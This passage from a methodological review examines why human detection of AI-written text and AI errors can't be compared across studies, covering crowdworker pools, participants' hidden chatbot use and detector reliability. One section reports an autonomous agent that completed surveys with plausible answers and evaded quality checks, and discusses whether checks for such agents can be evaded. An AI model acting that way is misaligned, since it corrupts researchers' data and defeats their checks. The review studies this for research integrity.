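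Better platforms get their quality partly by choosing who may join. Prolific reports in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era* (Gordon, 2026), a post on its own website, that it admits 13% of its waiting list, depending on demand, and that 55% of those people pass its checks. This means about 7% of the waiting list gets through. If Prolific admits more people or changes its checks, the pool will change even for a researcher who keeps the same entry rules.

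Celebi and colleagues recommend another round of selection, in which researchers recruit broadly for a baseline study and then invite back for the main study only the people who gave good answers. This should remove most careless participants, but those who remain may be more diligent than the people in an earlier study, and perhaps better at spotting errors.

CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* shows the average payment per task rising from about $1.05 in 2016 and 2017 to $1.50 in 2018, then falling to $1.44 by 2020. The company's data do not show why the average rose. Either longer tasks or better hourly pay would raise it, and the two might attract different people.

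### Crowdworkers and the public

Crowdworkers have long differed from the public in ways that could affect how well they detect AI errors and AI text. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of American Mechanical Turk workers had at least a college degree, compared with 36% of working adults in 2015 census data. Difallah's respondents were younger than the working-age population, and the American respondents had a median household income of about $47,000, compared with $57,000 nationally.

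These differences were not stable. Women made up 55% of the American workers in Difallah's survey, but 77% of respondents in Kay's unfiltered 2024 sample, also American, said they were men. The two surveys recruited differently, and careless respondents may misstate their gender. Even so, it would be unwise to use a demographic profile from 2017 to correct a 2024 sample.

Older participants did worse in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, in which 1,276 people classified images, audio and video as real or synthetic. Age explained only about 4% of the variation in scores, so a modest shift in a sample's average age would not change its result much.

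Differences in attitude are harder to correct with census figures. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared answers collected from Prolific in 2024 with answers from a sample that the polling company Ipsos recruited to match the American population. The two sets of answers did not always agree, even though Prolific can balance a sample by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

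Repeated national surveys can show how quickly the public is adopting chatbots, but applying their figures to Prolific assumes that its members adopted chatbots at the same pace. People who earn money by answering questions on a computer may well have started earlier and use chatbots more. To adjust a detection trend for familiarity with chatbots, a researcher needs to ask the participants themselves how much they use them, with the same question in every round.

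### The samples in detection studies

Published detection studies differ so much in who took part that it is hard to find two that can be usefully compared. The table lists six studies with different kinds of participants, including four about errors in code, answers or factual statements.

| Study | Model | Task | Participants and entry rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Tell machine text from human text | Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with over 1,000 completed tasks and more than 95% accepted |
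| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT | Find bugs in code | Contractors who had helped train ChatGPT, with a median of five years of Python |
| Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation bias*, 2025 | A version of GPT-4 | Judge which of two answers is right | People on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 97% |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini | Check whether sentences are accurate | People on Prolific |
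| Russell and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro | Tell AI articles from human articles | Freelancers on Upwork who called themselves native English speakers |
| Pădurean and colleagues, 2026 | A model that wrote code from students' descriptions | Find and repair bugs in code | Students in an introductory C course |

Clark's and Russell's teams set similar tasks four years apart, but with different models and different people. McAleese's and Pădurean's teams both studied bugs, one with experienced contractors and the other with beginners in a different programming language. The two studies that recruited through Prolific used different models and tasks. None of these pairs can show whether flaws are getting harder to find.

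The entry rules also don't hold experience with AI constant. Russell's team asked readers about their use of language models, and McAleese's contractors had obviously worked with one. In the other studies, people who qualified through a good platform record or a place on a programming course could have used chatbots for several hours a day or not at all.

Ramos's review is wider, covering 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Its main table records each study's content, population, sample size and findings, but has no column for pay, screening or experience with AI. Only one of the 30 summaries mentions participants' use of AI tools, and that study found that it had no significant effect on how well people recognized AI images. Other teams may have asked about AI use without Ramos including it, but the review doesn't give enough information to tell whether the pool has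 changed.

Roughly half of the 30 studies tested specialists such as surgeons, clinicians or lecturers, often in very small numbers. Seven had fewer than ten participants. The three largest studies included nearly half of the review's 3,537 participants. They tested Mechanical Turk workers, Hungarian-speaking readers, and a mixture of American students and other adults. Any average weighted by sample size would depend heavily on those three groups.

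Studies with the same purpose and almost the same date can disagree widely. Three studies used personal statements from applicants to medical or related programs. Two raters for a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Seventeen readers from medical school admissions were 56% accurate, and eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell AI-written statements from human ones. The statements, prompts and raters all varied, so it is unclear which caused the gap of about 40 points. If the physical therapy study had come out in 2023 and the other two in 2026, the same results would have looked like a steep decline in people's ability to detect AI text.

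What researchers tell participants can matter as much as who the participants are. In another study in the review, women who knew they might be talking to an AI identified their conversation partner with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for women who did not know.

### Reviews that pool studies from different years

Ramos did not calculate a pooled effect because the studies were too different, and could not test for a trend over time because the publications covered only two years. The conclusion that people have not meaningfully improved is based on a comparison with earlier assessments, which used different participants and items. Of the 34 accuracy estimates in the review, eight were reliably above 50% and one was reliably below it.

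Those counts depend on how Ramos measured uncertainty. Most studies did not report scores for individual raters, so Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size. The two poetry critics both picked out the AI poem, scoring 100%, but the confidence interval for two correct answers out of two extends down to about 34%. Small expert studies could therefore rarely count as better than chance.

The review also mixes different measures. One of its lowest figures, 28%, is a detection rate, the chance that language instructors correctly identified a machine translation. Instructors who were cautious about calling a text machine-translated could score this low even if they were good at telling the difference. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies found in searches up to December 2023, reports that varying performance measures made results hard to compare.

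Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* were right 51.2% of the time overall, but they recognized 64.6% of authentic items and only 38.8% of synthetic ones. Those rates give a d' of about 0.1 and a criterion of about +0.3, meaning that participants could barely tell the two apart and tended to call items real, a bias that overall accuracy does not show.

Two larger reviews pooled results statistically. *As good as chance* combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% across audio, images, text and video, and 52.0% for text alone. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still face images, with 13,197 participants, and found an average of 56.1%. The overall averages are almost the same, yet the first review concludes that people perform at chance and the second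 that they perform above it. The conclusions differ because the first review's estimate is less precise, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1% that includes 50%. A reader who compared only the conclusions might think that people had improved.

Stockner and colleagues also tested whether results varied with publication year, study quality, type of deepfake and the way participants responded. They report that these variables affected both overall accuracy and the gap between real and fake faces. An analysis of this kind, called a meta-regression, fits a line such as

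accuracy of a study = a + b × publication year + other terms

The coefficient b is the average difference between studies published a year apart, after allowing for the other terms, none of which describes the participants. If later studies used more realistic faces and also recruited people who had seen more deepfakes, b would combine the two effects. It would also include the effect of any shift towards platforms with more attentive participants. Adding a variable for the recruitment platform would not help much if nearly all the early studies used Mechanical Turk and nearly all the later ones used Prolific.

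Publication year is a loose measure of when people took part. Kay collected data between April and November 2024 and published in 2025, but another study published that year may have used participants from 2022 and a model from 2021. Random dating errors tend to flatten a trend, but the errors can distort it if, for example, studies in medical journals take longer to publish than those at computer science conferences and also recruit different people.

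A synthesis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of researchers based in Switzerland, covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants and reports trends in opposite directions. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people rate AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while skepticism towards visual misinformation has grown.

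In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), two of the panel's scientists attribute the trend in text to the growing sophistication of language models and the trend in images to public awareness. Both explanations are plausible, but the trends alone don't show which explanation applies to which trend. Image generators also improved over the same period, and the public heard a good deal about chatbots' mistakes. The experiments on text and images may simply have used different kinds of participants or falsehoods.

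The synthesis measured credibility, not detection. Lower ratings for fake pictures may only mean that people have become more suspicious. To test whether they have become better at telling fake pictures from genuine ones, researchers need the same participants to rate both. Warnings alone can lower ratings. When researchers gave participants corrective information in advance, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors, the perceived credibility of misinformation fell by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

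## Participants who use language models to do the task

A participant in an online study can use a language model to improve the wording of an answer or to decide what to answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy the explanation of a verdict has still reached the verdict alone. But if they ask it whether an article contains an error, they are relying on ChatGPT for the judgment that the researchers wanted to measure. Software agents can also complete a whole study, reading each page and clicking the buttons, so that no human judgment goes into the data.

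Most measurements of language model use come from tasks with written answers, and few separate help with wording from help with the decision. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) count both as "partial mediation" and warn that it is often hard to detect from the text alone.

### A summarization task on two platforms

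Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a task from an older study on Mechanical Turk around June 1, 2023. Workers earned $1 for condensing a medical abstract to about 100 words. The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracted more language model use than most tasks would. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

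The researchers trained a classifier for this one task because GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. Its human examples were the abstracts and 128 summaries that crowdworkers had written for the older study, before ChatGPT existed. Its machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT had generated from the task's instructions. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of the examples held back from training.

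The classifier then gave each new summary a probability of being machine-written. With a cutoff of 50%, it classed 21 of the 46 summaries as machine-written (46%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 61%). With a cutoff of 98%, it classed 15 as machine-written (33%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 45%). The published range of 33–46% comes only from the choice of cutoff, and sampling error widens the plausible range to roughly 20–60%.

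As a check, the researchers recorded keystrokes. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries and typed the other five in full. The classifier labeled all five typed summaries as human. Thirteen of the 41 had little overlap with the original abstract, and the classifier labeled ten of those as synthetic at the stricter cutoff, which fits with workers pasting in a chatbot's output. Both results support the classifier, but five typed summaries are too few to show that it rarely mislabels human writing. Its 99% accuracy applies to text that ChatGPT wrote entirely, not to text that a worker drafted and a chatbot polished.

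In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran the task on Prolific on July 3, 2023, with 168 participants and a retrained classifier. They used three methods to convert the classifier's probabilities into the share of summaries written with a language model. The estimates ranged from 33% to 35%, and their intervals together covered 26% to 43%. On July 23 they recruited 720 more people and randomly assigned them to nine versions of the task. The table shows the estimated share for each version, with 95% intervals.

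| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| To use their own words | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Not to use language models | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect. Directly asking them not to use language models, combined with either obstacle, lowered estimated use from 28% to 16%.

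The direct request also seems to have made participants less willing to admit using ChatGPT. When the researchers made no request and set no obstacle, 15.8% of participants said afterwards that they had used it for the task. With the direct request alone, only 3.0% said so, although the classifier's estimate was still 24.0%. Each version had only about 80 participants, so these figures are rough. A team that added such a request between rounds and relied on self-reports could record a steep fall in use that mostly reflected participants' reluctance to admit it. Across all nine versions, strict rules based on completion time and leftover text from ChatGPT's interface identified 31 users, of whom 11 admitted using it.

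The request not to use AI also lowered the share of the abstract's important keywords that people kept in their summaries by about 6%. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the version published in 2025, suggests that people became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract, even though the task allowed it. Such a request might similarly discourage participants in a fact-checking study from looking things up.

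### Self-reports and pasted text

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This figure is close to the classifier's estimate for the summarization task, but it is the share of people who had ever used a model on such questions, not the share of answers produced with one in a single study. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the participants sometimes used AI for help with writing and fewer than 10% did so very frequently.

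The most common reason participants gave for using language models was needing help to express their thoughts, so much of this use may not have changed their opinions. Many also used AI when they found the instructions unclear. Newer members of Prolific were more likely to report using it, so turnover on the platform could change how much participants use AI even if no individual changed their habits.

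Rilla's team got a higher figure by tracking copying and pasting. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That is closer to an upper limit on language model use than an estimate of it, because people also copy text for other reasons. For the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting and added several tests for bots. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, but a few people who had passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

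Xu and Malkin used a stricter rule in their July and August 2025 survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted at least once for each open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. The rule flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

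On Prolific, the rule flagged one of 50 people who took a survey twice as long, and none of the 50 whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI. These numbers are too small to show that length or the request made a difference. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as four versus zero about one time in eight.

Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% had used a language model. The fall from 84% may be partly a change in measurement, because they could not apply their usual rule, which relied on tracking copying and pasting. A more obvious, unintended effect was that 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the tracking script.

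### Agents that complete the whole study

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an autonomous agent that gave coherent, plausible survey answers and evaded quality checks. The paper does not establish that many such agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, where an agent would need a credible history and would have to get past checks for coordinated activity. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

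Measurements conflict on how many agents take part. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* flagged 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk respondents and at most 1% elsewhere. It used a check built by Prolific, which also funded the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in testing, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Even with no errors in 124 surveys, the true false-alarm rate could be about 2%, so a result of 1% or less is consistent with no agents at all. The check might also miss an agent designed to evade it. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not released the tool.

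The bot-like respondents flagged on Mechanical Turk answered inconsistently and showed poor comprehension, but three AI chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Bots like those on Mechanical Turk would lower accuracy in a detection study, while a capable agent could raise it.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates than Prolific's 1%. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to separate humans from AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The in-person group may have concentrated harder than the average online participant, so some of the online failures may have come from careless humans. It is hard to say which rates are more accurate without running these tests and Prolific's on the same respondents.

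### Why the estimates do not form a trend

It is tempting to put the figures for human participants in date order and read off how fast language model use has spread.

| Study | Date | Platform | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Classifier, on summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 3, 2023 | Prolific | Classifier, on summaries | 35% |
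| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 23, 2023 | Prolific | Classifier, on summaries | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published 2025 | Prolific | Reported use on open-ended questions | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Pasting or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Pasting or admission | 84% |

Estimates of language model use can't safely be compared across studies that used different tasks and detection methods. Taken at face value, they would show use falling by three-quarters on Prolific between 2023 and 2025, while chatbots were becoming far more popular. On Mechanical Turk, they would show use doubling. But condensing a medical abstract is harder than giving an opinion about drones, and a detection rule based on pasting misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Even the two Prolific estimates from July 2023, which used the same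 task and method, differ by 7 points. Their intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap, but the researchers had also raised the pay from £9 to £10 an hour.

Even when one detector is applied to several years of data, the estimated rise in AI use depends on which detector it is. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked language models to judge answers from four surveys run in 2021 and three run in 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the early answers and 31% of the later ones. The early answers predate ChatGPT, so the 6% are presumably false alarms. GPT-4 flagged 42% and 54%, a rise less than half as large. Another method, which compared each answer with answers that AI models had written in advance, flagged 0.2% and 2.1% at its strictest cutoff.

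All the detectors flagged more text as AI-written in the later surveys at these settings, so some increase is likely, but the estimate of its size depends almost entirely on the detector. The surveys also covered different topics and recruited from different places, including Reddit and Craigslist. Within the later group, GPT-3.5's figure was 49% for a Mechanical Turk survey in July 2023, 18% for a Prolific survey in March 2024 and 25% for another Mechanical Turk survey that June.

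Detectors also miss more as participants find better ways of using AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on answers that people had written before 2020 and on AI versions of them. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random AI response as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. The best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on answers that a model had written from the question alone. The best scores fell to 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers that a model had polished, and to 0.55 to 0.68 on answers from agents imitating particular people. If participants switched from pasting whole answers to using such agents, measured AI use could fall while actual use rose.

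### What countermeasures do to a repeated study

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language model use. Researchers who worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but some of the other 56 may have missed it or never looked. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

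Of the 44 who had noticed language model use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of those 31 had warned participants, and about a third had disabled copy and paste. The most common signs of model use were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Speed is a doubtful sign, though. Suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the Prolific summarization experiment, participants who admitted using a model were 22% faster overall, but they saved no significant time once the researchers had added obstacles to model use.

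Researchers also disagree about what to do with suspect answers. Of the 44, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them without special treatment. Some did more than one. Two detection studies with the same number of assisted participants could therefore report different scores because only one team removed them.

A countermeasure against language model use can improve one round of a study but make it less comparable with earlier rounds. Showing text as an image excludes people who depend on screen readers or translation software. It also stops participants from copying a name into a search engine, which can be a sensible way to check a fact. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that restricting a study to phones may reduce language model use, because switching to a chatbot is more awkward on a phone. That would change the participant pool and rule out most code review.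 They also suggest supervised or laboratory studies where authentic answers are crucial, but requiring people to come to a laboratory would also change the pool.

Rilla and colleagues caution that drawing attention to language models can make participants more suspicious. If a team added a warning about them in the third round of a detection study, participants might lower their response criterion, which could affect their detection scores.

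Platforms also introduce their own checks. Gordon's *Authenticity checks* described a new Prolific check for AI agents in February 2026 and reported 100% accuracy in the company's internal tests. A team that added this check in its next round might exclude participants whom earlier rounds would have let in. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against people trying to get around them.

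### When people only click a verdict

No published study appears to have measured how often participants consult a language model before clicking a verdict. This case matters most for detection studies, yet nearly all of the methods above depend on written answers. Wang's team improved on existing detectors by looking at patterns across a person's answers, such as how much the answers varied in length, but the method needs several open-ended questions.

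Researchers who collect clicked labels have mostly had to reason about the risk that participants use language models. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) argues that its workers were unlikely to have used ChatGPT, because they could label each piece of text within seconds and pasting it into a chatbot would have taken much longer, but the study could not prevent them from doing so. The argument is weaker for detection tasks with long items, because reading an article or a program closely takes minutes, while pasting it into a chatbot still takes seconds.

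Researchers can ask participants for a short explanation of each answer and inspect it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers chose one of two labels, rated their confidence and explained their choice, with copying disabled. The researchers rejected 49.2% of the submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless. They did not measure language model use, and a participant might well choose a label without help and then use a chatbot to write the explanation.

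Participants who use language models may not use them for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected language model users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, as were only 8 of the other 153 participants, so the gap may mostly reflect differences between the platforms.

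Response times have not settled the matter either. One research team had suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of its Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepts a critic's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to establish this. People who take advice from a model may not be faster, either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labeled text, some of them with suggestions from a language model on screen. The suggestions did not speed them up, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Those annotators received the suggestions openly, so the experiment shows how advice can affect clicked answers but not how often people seek it in secret.

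A larger study may soon provide better evidence. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a plan, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, to recruit about 3,000 people from Prolific, with comparison groups from other platforms, and measure their AI use and performance. Data collection is due to run until the end of December 2026.

Participants' use of chatbots to reach verdicts will also complicate comparisons between novices and experienced chatbot users until someone measures it directly. In the Prolific summarization experiment, people who often used ChatGPT were about 19 percentage points more likely than others to use it for the task. If frequent users also rely on chatbots more than novices do when reaching verdicts, their scores will partly reflect what the chatbots can detect.

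## Do people who know AI better detect more?

A rising share of frequent chatbot users will raise a study's scores only if those users detect more than other participants. The evidence that they do is strongest for AI prose, and much of it comes from nine freelancers. Studies of flaws in code and answers have mostly found that experience with AI makes little difference, and one suggests that experience can lead people to trust AI too much even as it improves their judgment.

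### Nine readers of AI prose

Russell and colleagues began by giving the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, to five readers whose experience with language models varied. One reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The other four caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 0.1. These four still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

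The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the top performer's. Together these five "experts" caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, a d' of more than 3. The false alarm rates in the paper's text and table differ slightly, at 52.5% and 51.7% for the first group and 3.3% and 4.0% for the experts, whose individual rates average 3.3%.

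Part of this gap comes from how the team chose the four additional experts. It tested ten people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had worked as writers or editors. Each candidate first labeled five difficult articles, which at most two of the original readers had labeled correctly. The five people who got at least four right then labeled the full set of 60, and four of them reached the pass mark of 54 correct.

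Six of the ten people with the right background did not qualify. The 92.7% is an average for people who had to score at least 90% to be included, on the same articles that served as their entrance test. Screening made sense because Russell's team wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, but the figure overstates how well frequent users do in general. Still, a person who guessed would have had only a 19% chance of passing the first test, so about two of the ten would have passed if they had all guessed, and five passed.

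It is also unclear which kind of experience mattered. One of the four poor performers used language models daily, though not for writing, and the other three had jobs that involved writing or editing. Neither frequent use nor a writing job was enough in this group, but the experts had both and used the models to write or edit. The experts knew particular words that chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the poor performers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

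### The same five readers on other models

The five experts then judged four more batches. The table shows the share of AI articles each expert caught. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a list of typical AI habits to avoid.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
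| 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Mean | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Mean without reader 3 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

Between GPT-4o and plain o1-pro text, the mean fell by 13 points. Reader 3's drop from 86.7% to 16.7% alone lowered the mean by 14 points, while the other four readers improved very slightly. The median didn't change. Someone who saw only the means would conclude that o1-pro's prose was much harder to detect, even though the majority votes barely changed.

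Reader 3 had begun to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The reader flagged none of the human articles in that batch as AI. With the usual correction for zero false alarms, the reader's ability to tell AI articles from human ones (d') fell from about 2.5 to 1.2. The criterion c rose from about 0.2 to 1.5, which means the reader had also become very reluctant to call anything AI.

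A panel of five is too small to show how common this failure is. If it affects one frequent user in ten, 59% of five-person panels would contain nobody like reader 3, and about a third would contain exactly one. Two teams recruiting from the same pool could therefore easily report means of 95% and 79% for the same model. If we treat the five readers as a sample of frequent users, a conventional 95% interval for the change between GPT-4o and o1-pro runs from a fall of 53 points to a rise of 27. Turnover is just as serious a problem at this size, because replacing reader 3 with someone like the other four would have raised the o1-pro mean by about 16 points.

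A majority vote protects against one such reader but not two, because with two, the vote is right about an AI article only if the other three readers all are. The vote also measures the group's performance, so it isn't comparable with the individual scores that most detection studies report.

New articles and practice could also have affected the later scores. Before the last batch, the researchers paid each reader $45 to write down the clues they looked for. This supplied the list for o1-pro and may also have sharpened the readers' attention. Experience with the specific model seems to have mattered less. Of the four readers who had never used Claude, three caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, reader 2, fell to 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles.

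The readers had a week for each batch and worked unsupervised, so they could have secretly used detection software. Reader 3 probably did not rely on a good detector, since the best commercial one in the study caught at least 90% of the AI articles in every batch.

### Analysts judging images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences among 32 United States intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, attended a half-hour lesson on the signs of AI images, and then judged 40 more. Before the lesson, accuracy varied little with how often the analysts used generative AI.

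| Use of generative AI | Accuracy before the lesson | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 68.4% | 60.5–76.1% |
| Occasional | 73.0% | 65.7–80.7% |
| Frequent or daily | 72.4% | 67.4–77.5% |

The intervals overlap heavily. Judging by their widths, frequent users could have done anywhere from about 5 points worse to 13 points better than rare users. These results can't show whether familiarity helped a little or not at all, but they suggest that an advantage as large as the one in Russell's study, about 42 points of accuracy, is very unlikely for these analysts and images.

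The false-alarm rates look more striking, at 40.5% for rare users and 18.5% for daily users. Kamali and colleagues give no intervals for either figure, and each subgroup had only about ten people. Their interval for the false-alarm rate of analysts without forensics experience is about 26 points wide. If the intervals for rare and daily users are similar, the 22-point gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 41 points.

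Fewer false alarms at much the same accuracy would also mean fewer detections. The test had roughly equal numbers of real and AI images, so the published figures imply that rare users caught about 77% of the AI images and frequent users about 63%. Sensitivity (d') was then about 1.0 for rare users and 1.2 for frequent users, with response criteria of −0.25 and +0.28. On these figures, the groups differed mainly in that frequent users were less inclined to call an image fake. The calculation is rough because the 18.5% false-alarm rate is for daily users only, while the accuracy figure covers frequent and daily users together.

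Accuracy varied somewhat more clearly with professional experience. Analysts with no background in digital forensics were right 62.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for those with less than a year of experience and 73.9% for those with more. (One sentence in the paper attributes the lowest figure to people with forensics experience, but the rest of the passage indicates that this is a mistake.) Any benefit seems to have come within the first year. Overall, the analysts scored 72%, no better than the members of the public who had scored about 75% on the larger collection that supplied the images.

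### Flaws in code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of flaw detection. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones. The false-alarm rate was therefore 26.1%, which gives a d' of about 0.6.

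Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, experience writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. Accuracy depended far more on the particular assertion. For a function that returned the items two lists had in common, only 10% of programmers noticed that the assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. For another function, 82% rejected the faulty assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

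Programming experience did help developers write secure code in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, a study by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026). They asked 159 developers from Upwork to build part of a web application with a free or paid version of Google's Gemini, or with no AI, and scored the working programs from 0 to 5 for security. An extra standard deviation of programming experience, roughly five years, multiplied the odds of passing a security check by 1.43 according to the paper's text, or 1.23 according to its table. Security experience had no significant effect, and developers who had it scored slightly lower on average (1.95 against 2.20).

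This is only indirect evidence about finding flaws. A developer can write a safe program without noticing a mistake by Gemini, and a third of the participants had no AI to correct. But eleven Gemini users said they relied on their own knowledge to check its suggestions, and another said they did not know enough about security to tell whether the code was unsafe.

Experienced programmers may not check AI code very differently from beginners. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who program for research and found that their ways of checking varied little with experience. Over half simply ran the code. But respondents with less than about four years of programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while more experienced respondents trusted themselves more than the AI.

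### Flaws in answers, and too much trust

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that experience can have opposing effects at the same time. Its 199 participants, recruited on Prolific, answered six factual questions after seeing a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. They could search the web or consult other chatbots. The researchers also measured how much participants trusted chatbots, how familiar each topic felt, and "chatbot literacy", which is how well people said they understood a list of AI terms.

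When the chatbot was wrong, an increase of one standard deviation in literacy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, in trust by about 0.7, and in felt familiarity with the topic by about 0.6. When the chatbot was right, trust and familiarity increased the odds of a correct answer. These opposite effects canceled out over all the questions, so neither trust nor familiarity had a significant effect on overall accuracy. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss an effect of experience on how people respond to errors. This may apply to the programmers who judged assertions.

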